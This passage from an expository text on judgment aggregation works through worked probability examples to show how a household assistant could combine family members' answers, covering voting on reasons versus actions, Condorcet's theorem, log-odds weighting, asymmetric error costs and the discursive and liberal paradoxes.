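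An assistant can choose the right action for the wrong reasons. Hartmann and Sprenger accept that the reasons behind a right decision sometimes don't matter. A city that rejects a new harbor because it wrongly thinks the harbor would lose money has still made the right decision if the harbor would have ruined a marine reserve. But a job applicant whom a company turns down for a mistaken reason can challenge the rejection, even if there was also a good reason for it.

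Reusing stored answers creates a further problem for a household assistant. Suppose the majority wrongly believes both that the child has no fever and that enough hours have passed since her last dose. The assistant sends no reminder, which happens to be right. An hour later, a second reading convinces everyone that she does have a fever. If the assistant still relies on its earlier answer about the hours, it sends a reminder for a dose that comes too soon.

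### Rules between the two votes

A household could compromise by counting opinions on both the reasons and the action. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009) studied a family of rules that do this in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*. Each rule scores a yes as 1 and a no as 0, averages the group's answers to each question, and chooses the consistent set of answers closest to those averages. A number *t* sets how much the answers about the action count. At *t* = 0 the rule is a vote on the reasons, at *t* = 1 all the questions count equally, and as *t* grows without limit the rule becomes a vote on the action.

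In the dose example, the averages are 2/3 for the fever, 2/3 for the hours and 1/3 for the dose. With *t* = 1, the distance from "yes, yes, give it" is 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. The distance from "yes, no, don't give it" is also 4/3, and a tie counts against the dose. Any *t* below 1 therefore produces a reminder, and any *t* of 1 or more produces none. Three people can disagree in only this one way, so in a home of three every rule in the family gives the same actions as one of the two plain votes, and none is a compromise between them.

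Hartmann and colleagues found that, in large groups, each rule has a competence threshold above which it almost certainly approves the action when both conditions hold. The threshold is 0.5 for a vote on the reasons, 0.618 for the rule with *t* = 1, and 0.707 for a vote on the action. The last is highest because, below 0.707, each person is more likely than not to make at least one mistake and vote no. A large group below its threshold refuses almost every time, so it is no more accurate than an assistant that never acts. They report an exception that matters at home, which is that small groups with low competence approve too many actions by chance when they vote on the reasons.

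They also compared these rules with an ideal decision-maker who knows *p* and *q* and uses each answer as evidence to calculate the probability that both conditions hold. With eleven people and *q* = 0.7, the vote on the reasons came very close to this ideal. It also does so with three people. At *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, the best possible rule sends the reminder only if both conditions pass and at least one passes unanimously. This rule is right 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for the plain vote on the reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions*, had already considered a version of the vote on the reasons that accounts for the size of the majorities.

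An assistant that calculates in this way has to estimate how competent people are. Hartmann and colleagues found that overestimating is safer than underestimating. In the invented household, where competence is 0.7, an assistant that estimated it at 0.9 would follow the vote on the reasons and lose almost no accuracy. An assistant that estimated it at 0.6 would wait until all three people accepted both conditions, and its accuracy would drop to 77.5 percent.

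### Wrong doses and missed doses

Overall accuracy treats a dose that the child should not have as no worse than one she needed and didn't get. The two methods make these errors at different rates. At *p* = 0.7, when exactly one condition fails, the vote on the reasons wrongly approves the dose 16.9 percent of the time and the vote on the action 11.4 percent. When both conditions hold, they wrongly refuse it 38.5 and 51.5 percent of the time. With *q* = 0.5, the errors over 1,000 evenings would be:

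| Competence | Method | Wrong doses | Missed doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Vote on the reasons | 96 | 96 |
| 0.7 | Vote on the action | 63 | 129 |
| 0.9 | Vote on the reasons | 14 | 14 |
| 0.9 | Vote on the action | 11 | 24 |

At a competence of 0.7, switching to a vote on the action prevents about 33 wrong doses and causes about 33 more missed ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong dose is at all worse than a missed one. At 0.9, it prevents only two or three wrong doses and causes about ten more missed ones, so a wrong dose would have to be more than four times as bad as a missed one to justify the switch.

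Alabert and Farré prove a more general result, giving the rate of wrong approvals a weight *w* and the rate of wrong refusals a weight 1 − *w*. With equal weights, the vote on the reasons is better for any odd number of people and any competence above one half. With three people, it stays better as long as *w* is below their competence, so at 0.7 a wrong approval can weigh up to 2.3 times as much as a wrong refusal. This method favours the vote on the reasons more than the count of evenings does, because it compares the rates without considering how often each situation arises. With *q* = 0.5, evenings when the child should not have the dose are three times as common as evenings when she should.

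Hartmann and colleagues also counted a wrong approval as worse than a wrong refusal, and found that voting on the reasons still did best. But they assumed eleven people and conditions that hold 70 percent of the time, and they treated a wrong approval as at most twice as bad as a wrong refusal. Giving a dose too soon could be far more than twice as bad as giving it late.

Neither plain vote is good enough for a danger like that, because 63 wrong doses in 1,000 evenings is still a lot. If all three people had to accept both conditions, the rate of wrong approvals when one condition fails would be below 1 percent, but the child would miss 88 percent of the doses she needed.

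Voting on the reasons does let a household be stricter about one reason than another, which a vote on the action does not. Suppose the household worries much more about a dose that comes too soon than about one given without a fever. It could require all three people to agree that enough hours have passed, but only a majority to agree that the child has a fever. When the child has a fever but the last dose was too recent, the household would then approve the dose 2.1 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent if it voted on the action. However, it would also refuse 73 percent of the doses that the child needs.

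### Where a home departs from the model

Independent errors are the least realistic assumption. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, note that people talk to each other, share evidence and live in the same surroundings, any of which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all rely on the same thermometer reading, which is right 70 percent of the time, and still judge the hours separately. They will always agree about the fever, so the dose pattern can't occur and the two methods always give the same answer. A second thermometer would therefore help more than changing how the votes are counted. With only one, the group's answer is right 77.4 percent of the time, about three points less than with independent errors.

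Competence also varies with the situation. If someone gave a dose and forgot to write it on the chart, everyone who trusts the chart is likely to be wrong. Dietrich and List therefore assume only that people tend to be competent, meaning that evidence helps them more often than it misleads them. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but their accuracy levels off below 100 percent, because adding people who read the same chart doesn't correct the chart's errors.

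The two conditions may not be independent either. A fever often returns as the last dose wears off, so the child is more likely to have one when enough hours have passed. Suppose each condition still holds on half of all evenings, but both hold on 40 percent and both fail on another 40 percent. At *p* = 0.7, the vote on the reasons is right 79.3 percent of the time and the vote on the action 76.2 percent. A realistic link between the conditions can therefore reverse the result, mainly because the child now needs the dose more often.

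In a home with only two adults, the two methods give the same result if a tie counts as a no, because both people accept every condition exactly when both support the dose. In homes of any size, some people won't have an opinion on every question. Carla may not know when the child last had medicine because she was at work all day. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* points out that the earlier comparisons all assume that everyone answers every question. Most also assume that everyone is equally competent, which isn't true if Ben is a nurse.

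People may not answer honestly even if they all want what is best for the child. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, let voters with a shared goal say whatever serves it best. They prove that, in equilibrium, voting on the reasons can produce any result that voting on the action can, and sometimes a better one. In the proof, voters who support the dose say yes to both conditions and voters who oppose it say no to both, so the vote on the reasons reproduces the vote on the action.

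This removes the disadvantage that Bovens and Rabinowicz found for small groups, but only if people know when to use the code. It also makes the assistant's record unreliable. Ben would say the child has no fever, although he thinks she has one, so the assistant could no longer use his answer to decide whether to call a doctor.

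## How much the best-informed person's view should count

The comparison of the two votes assumed that Ana, Ben and Carla are equally competent, but on some questions one of them knows much more than the others. When the assistant asks whether the washing machine's hose is watertight, Ben has a 0.9 chance of being right, while Ana and Carla each have a 0.6 chance. Ben thinks the hose leaks, and the other two think it is fine. If all three votes count equally, the assistant will conclude that the hose is fine. For a yes-or-no question like this one, an exact formula gives how much more Ben's vote should count.

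### Condorcet's theorem in a small group

The comparison of the two votes relied on Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. For an odd number of equally competent people with independent errors, the majority becomes more accurate with every pair who join, as long as their competence *p* is above one half, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also state that if *p* is below one half, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches zero.

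*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that adding people helps. Two new voters can change the result only when the existing majority leads by one vote. In that case, they correct a wrong majority if both are right and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. Corrections are more common when *p*, each person's chance of being right, is above one half. Going from one person to three adds *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) to the accuracy, so at *p* = 0.6 it rises from 60 to 64.8 percent.

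The theorem's best-known claim is about large groups, so it is of little use at home. At *p* = 0.6, a majority vote is right 71 percent of the time with seven people and 77 percent with thirteen, and reaching 95 percent takes about 65 people. One of the proofs by Shteingart and colleagues guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − 24/*n* for *n* people at this competence, which guarantees nothing for groups of fewer than 25. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, also point out that the behavior of very large groups isn't meaningful when there are only a few experts.

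The claim that adding people helps applies to a group of three only if everyone is equally competent. Suppose Ben lives alone and is right about hoses 90 percent of the time. Ana and Carla, who are each right 60 percent of the time, then move in, and the three decide by majority. If their judgments are independent, all three are right with probability 0.324, Ben and exactly one of the others with probability 0.432, and only Ana and Carla with probability 0.036. The majority is therefore right 79.2 percent of the time, almost 11 percentage points less than Ben alone.

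Average competence doesn't reveal this problem. The average here is 0.7, and a majority of three people with a competence of 0.7 each would be right 78.4 percent of the time, slightly less than this household's 79.2 percent. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, explain that an uneven group does better than an even one with the same average because its most competent members more than make up for the weakest. They argue that it would be a mistake to treat this as a benefit of diversity. Majority voting does well in the invented household only because the voters include Ben, who would be right more often alone.

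### Deriving the weights from Bayes' rule

Suppose that, before anyone speaks, the hose is as likely to leak as to hold. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a leak by how much more often that evidence would appear if there were a leak than if there were none. Ben says "it leaks" 90 percent of the time when a hose leaks and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't, so his answer multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Ana's answer that the hose is fine divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and so does Carla's. If their errors are independent, the assistant can combine all three:

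odds of a leak = 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1.

The hose therefore leaks with a probability of 80 percent, even though most of the household thinks it is fine.

The assistant can turn this multiplication into a vote by taking logarithms. Each person's yes or no gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), called the log-odds weight, and the answer with the greater total wins. The table uses natural logarithms, but any base gives the same winner.

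| Competence | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

For every possible combination of answers, the weighted vote gives the more probable conclusion, so no other way of counting the same votes is more accurate.

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Lloyd Shapley had proved it independently in 1979, and he and Grofman later learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics.

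Shapley and Grofman point out that a person's weight depends only on that person's competence, so an assistant that has worked out Ben's weight on plumbing can keep using it when a lodger moves in or Carla goes on holiday. But Ben's influence also depends on the other people's weights. With a weight of 2.20, he decides every question when the other weights add up to 0.82, but he may decide very few if he lives with several plumbers.

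### The test for three people

Although the weights can take any value, a weighted vote among three people who are all better than chance can work in only two ways, leaving ties aside. Either one person outweighs the other two together and always decides, or any two people outvote the third, as in a plain majority vote. If *p*₁ is the highest competence, the assistant should follow that person alone when

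*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) > [*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)] × [*p*₃/(1 − *p*₃)],

and should follow the majority when the inequality points the other way. In words, it compares the expert's odds of being right with the product of the other two people's odds.

On the hose, Ben's odds are 9 and the product of Ana's and Carla's odds is 2.25, so the assistant should follow Ben. Suppose the household then asks whether leftover chicken is still safe to eat. Ana cooks most often and has a competence of 0.8, while Ben and Carla have 0.7 each. Ana's odds are 4 and the product of the other two's odds is 5.4, so the assistant should follow the majority. The majority is right 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Ana alone.

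When the other two people are equally competent, the expert has to be this good to deserve the only vote:

| Competence of each of the others | The expert should decide alone above |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The best-informed person needs only a fairly small lead in accuracy to outweigh the others when they are barely better than chance, but has to be almost infallible to do so when their judgment is good.

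The expert can also lose the deciding vote without becoming less competent. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, three people have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule is to follow the third. If the first person improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a plain majority vote, which is right 71.9 percent of the time. So if Carla takes a course in home repairs, Ben may no longer have the deciding vote about the hose.

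Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017), in *Are Two Better than One?*, apply a similar test to growing groups. Adding two people to an odd-numbered group that votes by simple majority makes it more accurate if the newcomers' log-odds weights add up to more than the weight of any existing member. For example, if two people with competences of 0.6 and 0.65 join a home of three people with a competence of 0.7 each, the majority's accuracy rises from 78.4 to 79.6 percent, even though both newcomers are less competent than the existing members.

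In larger homes, weighted voting can be a compromise between following one expert and giving everyone an equal vote. Shapley and Grofman describe five people, two with a competence of 0.9 and three with 0.6. Either expert alone is right 90 percent of the time, and a simple majority of the five is right 87.7 percent of the time. With log-odds weights, the two experts decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which raises accuracy to 92.7 percent. But Abramowitz and Mattei give an example in which one person with a competence of 0.9 outweighs four others combined, whose competences are 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6.

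How often a household assistant should follow one person depends on how widely competence varies. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) drew the competences of a panel at random and found that, under some assumptions about their distribution, following the expert was far more likely to be the best rule than following the majority. For three people whose chances of being right are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, following the best person is the better rule in about 68 percent of households. On average, the best person is right 87.5 percent of the time and the majority 84.4 percent. If those chances range only from 0.6 to 0.8, the majority does better on average, at 78.4 percent against 75 percent for the best person. These figures assume that the assistant knows who the best person is, which it would first have to learn.

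### Two people who disagree

In a home with two adults, the weighted vote on a yes or no question always follows the better-informed one, whose answer has the greater weight. Suppose Ana is away and Ben and Carla disagree about the hose. The odds are 9/1.5 = 6 to 1 that Ben is right. If they agree, the odds are 13.5 to 1 that they are right. Carla's answer changes how sure the assistant should be, but not which answer is more probable, so the weighted vote is right 90 percent of the time, the same as Ben alone.

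A rule that treats Ben and Carla equally is considerably less accurate. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show that if two people settle disagreements by tossing a coin, their accuracy is the average of their competences, which is 75 percent for Ben and Carla.

This may seem unfair to Carla, who must sometimes know something that Ben doesn't. The rule ignores those occasions because it uses a single competence figure for each person, averaged over all hoses. Suppose Ben is sure on 80 percent of occasions and is then right 95 percent of the time. When he is unsure, he is right 70 percent of the time. His overall competence is still 0.9. Carla is sure on only 20 percent of occasions and is then right 90 percent of the time. Otherwise she is close to guessing, so her overall competence is still 0.6.

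If both report how sure they are, the assistant can judge each of them by how often they are right at that level of confidence. It should then follow Carla whenever she is sure and Ben isn't, for instance because she has just put her hand under the hose and felt water. If their confidence levels are independent, this happens on 4 percent of occasions and raises overall accuracy from 90 to 90.8 percent. The gain is small because Carla is seldom sure, but there would be none if the assistant didn't ask about confidence.

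### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, the calculation has treated both answers as equally likely at the start and both mistakes as equally bad. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) drop both assumptions. The weights stay the same, but the total needed for a yes changes. The assistant should say yes only if

(prior odds of yes) × (odds from the answers) > (cost of a wrong yes) / (cost of a wrong no).

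The prior odds are the odds before anyone has answered.

For the chicken, a wrong yes means that someone eats spoiled food, and a wrong no means that the household throws away a good dinner. Suppose the prior odds are even. The possible answers then give these odds that the chicken is safe:

| Who says the chicken is safe | Odds that it is safe |
|---|---|
| All three | 21.8 to 1 |
| Ana and one other | 4 to 1 |
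| Ben and Carla, but not Ana | 1.4 to 1 |
| Ana alone | 1 to 1.4 |
| Ben or Carla alone | 1 to 4 |
| Nobody | 1 to 21.8 |

If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, any two people can approve the chicken. If a wrong yes is twice as bad, approval still takes two people, but one of them must be Ana. If it is between 4 and 21.8 times as bad, the best rule for this household is that any objection blocks the action.

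Unanimity is much less accurate than a majority vote here, at 68.7 percent against 82.6, but it makes fewer of the expensive mistakes. Over 1,000 evenings, counting a wasted dinner as 1 and a bad meal as 20, the costs would be:

| Rule | Bad meals | Wasted dinners | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 87 | 87 | 1,827 |
| Ana and at least one other | 51 | 136 | 1,156 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 304 | 484 |
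| Always throw the chicken away | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Requiring unanimity gives the lowest loss, but only slightly lower than throwing the chicken away every time. If a wrong yes were more than 21.8 times as bad as a wrong no, the household should stop asking and always throw the chicken away. Nitzan and Paroush prove in general that when the prior odds and the harm from each kind of mistake favor one answer strongly enough, the advisers can't change the decision even if they all agree.

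A household with only two adults can also need unanimity. In the hose example, the odds that yes is the right answer are 6 to 1 if Ben approves and Carla objects, and 13.5 to 1 if both approve. If a wrong yes is 10 times as bad as a wrong no, the odds must be better than 10 to 1, so both have to approve. Carla's vote made no difference when the two errors were equally bad, but now her objection can stop the machine.

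Prior odds can matter as much as costs. In the flood example, a leak cost 2,000 euros and a night's delay cost 2, so a wrong yes was 1,000 times as bad as a wrong no. If Ana, Ben and Carla all say the hose is fine, their answers give odds of only 20 to 1. The assistant should then run the machine only if it was more than 98 percent sure of the hose before asking, perhaps because the hose is new. If it was 99 percent sure, any one objection should keep the machine off. If it was 99.9 percent sure, it can run the machine even if Ana and Carla both object, but not if Ben does.

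When the dangerous mistake is doing nothing, the same reasoning favors the opposite rule. If failing to call a doctor is 20 times as bad as calling one needlessly, and the three people are as competent to judge this as they were in the chicken example, the assistant should call unless all three say it isn't necessary. Letting anyone block any action would be harmful here, because one person could stop the call.

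In larger homes, unanimity can be stricter than necessary. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, calculate the best required majority from the initial bias towards one answer, people's ability and the size of the group. When everyone is equally competent, the decision depends on how many more people say yes than no. If each person is right 70% of the time, yes and no are equally likely to be correct at the outset, and a wrong yes is 20 times as bad as a wrong no, yes must lead by at least four votes. Three people can't reach that lead, four must be unanimous, and in a group of six, five can overrule one objector.

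People may also be better at recognising one answer than the other. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extends the result to a more general model that allows for this. Suppose Ben is a worrier who reports a leak in 95 percent of leaking hoses but also in 15 percent of sound ones. His report of a leak multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.95/0.15, or about 6. His report that a hose is sound multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.85/0.05, or 17. His reassurance should therefore count for more than his warnings. The best rule is still a weighted vote with an adjusted threshold.

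### Whether people have a reason to answer honestly

Even people who all want the correct answer can have a reason to misreport their judgments if a rule gives too much weight to the wrong person. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) describes a committee of one infallible expert and two ordinary members who vote by simple majority. The ordinary members can make the committee infallible by always voting on opposite sides, so that the expert breaks the tie. Ana and Carla could do the same on plumbing, with one always saying the hose is fine and the other always saying it leaks. The majority's accuracy would rise from 79.2 to 90 percent, but the assistant would learn nothing from either of them.

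Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that under the best weighted rule, nobody can improve the result by answering dishonestly if everyone shares the same goal and the others answer honestly. If someone could, the assistant could build that person's trick into its rule and get a better one, so the original rule wouldn't have been the best. The proof doesn't apply if Carla says the hose leaks only because she wants a quiet night, since her goal then differs from the others'.

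### People who are usually wrong

A person with competence below 0.5 has a negative log-odds weight, so the formula counts their vote toward the opposite option. Someone who is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as someone who is right 70 percent of the time, as long as the assistant reverses the less accurate person's answers.

Suppose that on some question Ben is right 80 percent of the time, Ana 70 percent and Carla 30 percent. If their votes count equally, the majority is right only 67.4 percent of the time. If the assistant ignores Carla, it follows Ben and is right 80 percent of the time. Reversing Carla's vote would raise its accuracy to 82.6 percent, so ignoring her brings most of the benefit.

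Avoiding negative weights is probably also the better policy. Abramowitz and Mattei note that people who know their weight is negative might reverse their own votes, and the assistant would then turn those corrected votes back into mistakes. They examine weights that can't fall below zero, which removes such people from the vote. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, goes further and gives everyone a weight of at least 1, so nobody formally loses their vote, while more competent people can have more weight. This minimum need not make a small household less accurate. If Ben has a weight of 3 and Ana and Carla have 1 each, Ben still decides and the accuracy is still 80 percent.

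Competence is also unlikely to stay far below 0.5 across a broad range of questions. Dietrich (2008) observes in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that people who notice they are usually wrong can start choosing the opposite of what seems right to them. On a particular question, however, misleading evidence can make everyone likely to be wrong, which leads to Dietrich's main objection.

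### Whether competence and independence can both hold

Condorcet's theorem and the log-odds weights both assume that people are competent and that their errors are independent. Dietrich argues that the usual defences of these two assumptions rely on different ideas of probability.

Dietrich argues that we can't justify assuming both competence and independence at once. Ben's record on many hoses supports a competence of 0.9. But across many hoses, his errors and those of Ana and Carla tend to occur together, because a hose can leak inside the wall and leave the floor dry, which would mislead all three. Their errors may well be independent if we consider one particular hose and hold fixed everything that could influence more than one of them, such as the dry floor, so that only personal factors remain, like how well each of them slept. But then Ben's record on other hoses no longer gives his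 chance of being right about this one. He is probably wrong if the evidence is misleading, and the assistant can't tell whether it is misleading without knowing whether the hose leaks.

Dietrich says that the criticism also applies to versions of the theorem about groups of limited size. The chicken example shows how much it can matter for three people. Suppose the evidence is clear on 80 percent of evenings, when Ana has a competence of 0.95 and Ben and Carla each have 0.8. On the other 20 percent, the chicken smells fine but is spoiled, or smells odd but is safe, and Ana's competence falls to 0.2 and Ben's and Carla's to 0.3. Within each kind of evening, their errors are independent. Their overall competences are still 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so the assistant's records on each person would be the same as before.

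| | Errors independent | Evidence sometimes misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Ana alone | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 82.6% | 79% |
| Odds that a unanimous yes is right | 21.8 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 |

The majority is now slightly less accurate than Ana, so the three-person test gives the wrong result. More seriously, if a wrong yes is 20 times as bad as a wrong no, the household should not eat the chicken even when all three people approve it, but an assistant that assumed their judgments were independent would serve it.

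One reply to Dietrich is to assume only that people tend to be competent. Larger groups are still more accurate under this weaker assumption, provided everyone is equally competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems defines the assumption precisely as competence being above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Dietrich also finds it plausible that groups usually do better than single members. In the chicken example, three people like Ben would be right 76 percent of the time by majority vote, compared with 70 percent for one of them. This supports asking several people, but it doesn't determine how much more Ana's vote should count than Ben's.

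Shapley and Grofman suggest a more practical remedy: group people whose errors are linked and treat each group as one voter. If Ben and Carla both go by the date on the packet, they will always agree, so their two votes contain no more information than one. Ana's odds of 4 exceed their shared odds of 2.3, so the assistant should follow Ana. Shapley and Grofman expect this method to work well when the links between groups are weak. It would not help on evenings when the smell misleads everyone.

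The assistant could also apply Bayes' rule without assuming independence, which is needed only for multiplying everyone's odds. If it knew how often all three people were right together and how often they were wrong together, it could calculate the odds of 6.1 to 1 directly. But it would need records of how often their answers are right or wrong together, as well as a score for each person, and a household may not face enough similar questions to provide those records. Without them, it is safer for the assistant to treat agreement as weaker evidence than the formula implies, especially when a wrong yes could hurt someone.

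## When each person knows about a different matter

Members of a household often know about different parts of a decision, so nobody is best informed about all of it. Suppose Ana has just taken the sick child's temperature and Ben gave the child her last dose, while Carla has been at work all day. The assistant could take Ana's word on whether there is a fever and Ben's word on whether enough hours have passed since the last dose, then decide whether to send the reminder.

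List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, calls division by topic the distributed premise-based procedure. The group assigns each reason to the members who specialise in it, the specialists take a majority vote on it, and the group derives the action from the results. In a home, each reason usually has only one specialist, so the assistant follows a different person on each. Like a vote on the reasons by the whole household, this procedure never produces a contradiction and treats questions unequally, but it also treats people unequally.

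### How much accuracy the household gains

Suppose Ana is right about the fever and Ben is right about the hours, each 95 percent of the time. Each of the three people is right 60 percent of the time on matters that aren't their own, and their errors are independent. Division by topic then gets both reasons right 90.3 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

When all three vote on each reason, two people who are little better than guessing can outvote the one who knows. The majority is right about the fever when all three are right (34.2 percent of the time), when Ana and exactly one other person are right (45.6 percent), or when only Ben and Carla are right (1.8 percent), for a total of 81.6 percent. The total for the hours is the same, so the majority is right about both reasons 66.6 percent of the time. If Ana decides alone, she is right about both only 57 percent of the time, because she is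 little better than guessing about the hours.

| Rule | Both reasons right | Action right |
|---|---|---|
| Division by topic | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| Majority vote on each reason | 66.6% | 83.3% |
| Ana decides alone | 57.0% | 78.5% |
| Vote on the action | No answer on the reasons | 82.2% |

The last column assumes that each condition holds on half of all evenings, independently of the other. Zoi Terzopoulou and Ulle Endriss show in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* that, under this assumption, a rule that settles the reasons first is right about the action with a probability of one half plus half the chance of getting both reasons right. This is because a household that gets at least one reason wrong still picks the right action half the time, by luck. Ana alone barely beats the 75 percent that an assistant would score by never sending a reminder.

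Weighting each reason by its log-odds of being right would give the same answers here as dividing decisions by topic, because a specialist's odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the other two people's odds multiply to only 2.25 to 1. The assistant should let Ben and Carla outvote Ana about fevers only if each of them would be right about fevers more than 81 percent of the time.

Dividing questions by topic has a drawback in larger groups, because fewer people judge each question. List proves that specialists still do better if their accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is often low. If 50 people are each right 60 percent of the time on each of two reasons, splitting them into two groups of 25 gives better results once specialising raises their accuracy above 64 percent. If they start at 75 percent, they need to reach 83 percent.

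Terzopoulou and Endriss work out when people in very small groups should specialise. Their example is a hiring committee that has one day to assess two research papers, where anyone who reads both judges each less accurately. With two people, each should always read just one paper, since two equally good readers who toss a coin over disagreements are no more accurate than one. With three people who are right 60 percent of the time when they judge both papers, two should specialise if that raises their accuracy to at least 64.8 percent.

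Ana's case differs from the committee's because she doesn't get worse at reading a thermometer when the assistant also asks her about the last dose. If extra questions don't make people less accurate, asking everyone about everything can't reduce accuracy as long as the assistant weights the answers correctly. The main reason to ask less is that the questions annoy people.

List also warns that the result depends on who counts as a specialist. In the earlier dose example, Ana said yes to both conditions, Ben accepted only the fever and Carla accepted only the hours. If Ana settles the fever and Ben the hours, the assistant sends no reminder, but if Carla settles the hours instead, it does. Three of the six ways to assign the two questions to different people lead to a reminder. The household therefore needs to choose its specialists for a reason unrelated to the outcome, such as who took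 the temperature.

### When both specialists reject what their answers imply

Suppose Carla is still at work, and Ana and Ben each answer both questions.

| | Does the child have a fever? | Have enough hours passed? | Give the dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Each on their own matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ana and Ben both oppose the dose. But if the assistant accepts Ana's judgment about the fever and Ben's about the hours, it has to conclude that the child should have the dose.

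Dietrich and List (2007) prove in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* that such cases can't always be avoided. They consider rules that accept every combination of consistent opinions, give at least two people the final say on at least one question each, and adopt any answer on which everyone agrees. If the questions are connected as the fever, the hours and the dose are, no such rule always gives consistent answers. The connection they require is fairly weak. "There is a fever" and "enough hours have passed" are each compatible with "don't give the dose", but the three can't all be true together.

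Giving specialists weaker rights doesn't solve the problem. Dietrich and List show that it remains even if each specialist can only block answers to their own question, as long as the household must answer every question. Blocking "no" then amounts to deciding "yes". The problem also remains if each question belongs to a group of specialists who have the final say only when they all agree.

The name comes from a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen about personal freedom. In Dietrich and List's version, two men called Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read his copy, and if he does, he wants Prude to read it too. Prude would rather neither of them read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it too, to know what Lewd has been exposed to. So both accept the rule "if Lewd reads it, Prude reads it". If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd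 reads the book and Prude doesn't, which breaks the one rule they agree on.

Herzberg (2017), in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity*, proves that the clash also arises when people report probabilities instead of yes or no answers. Suppose Ana gives the fever a probability of 95 percent and the hours 40 percent, while Ben gives 40 and 95. If the two conditions are independent, both people put the chance that the child needs the dose at 38 percent, but the specialists' figures, Ana's for the fever and Ben's for the hours, give 90 percent.

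This can happen with amounts too. Dietrich and List (2026) extend the vote on the reasons to quantities such as national income, which a panel can calculate from its estimates of the number of workers and the output per worker. At home, the cost of running a heater is the price of electricity multiplied by the amount used. Suppose Ana knows that the price is 30 cents a unit and guesses that the heater used 100 units, while Ben knows that it used 200 units and guesses that the price is 20 cents. Ana expects to pay 30 euros and Ben expects to pay 40. Both think the cost is under 50 euros, but it is actually 60.

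### Whether to follow the specialists or the unanimous answer

When people have rights over their private lives, as Lewd and Prude do, Dietrich and List think the choice between those rights and unanimity depends on how much a group values individual liberty. When the rights rest on expertise and the questions have correct answers, the choice depends partly on which principle is right more often. They leave that open because it depends on how competent people are and whether their errors are linked. The invented household already includes assumptions about both, so the assistant can calculate which principle is right more often there.

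Ana's "yes" multiplies the odds of a fever by 19 and Ben's "no" divides them by 1.5, which leaves odds of 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 92.7 percent. The same calculation gives 92.7 percent for the hours. The probability that the child needs the dose is therefore 0.927², or 86 percent, although both people reject it. If Carla came home and said "no" to both conditions, that probability would still be 80 percent.

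Unanimity is weak evidence here because each person's objection rests on the belief they are less likely to be right about. Ana opposes the dose only because of the hours, which Ben knows about, and Ben opposes it only because of the fever, which Ana has measured. (Agreement can be similarly misleading when people's wishes conflict as well as their beliefs.)

An assistant that asked only about the dose would miss this. If all it heard was two noes, it should put the chance that the child needs the dose at about 8 percent. A joint refusal is usually a good sign that the dose is wrong, and the assistant can recognise the exception only if it knows the reasons. The dose is a case where it makes good sense to take the "holistic" view of collective decisions that Dietrich (2012) describes in *Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma*, which lets people's judgments about other questions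 overrule even an overwhelming majority on the question being decided.

The conclusion depends heavily on how accurate the specialists are on their own matters. If Ana and Ben were each right 80 percent of the time on their own matter and still 60 percent on the other's, the probability that the child needs the dose would fall from 86 to 53 percent. If their accuracy on their own matters were below about 78 percent, the unanimous refusal would be more likely to be right than the specialists' combined answers.

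### Keeping the veto when the action is risky

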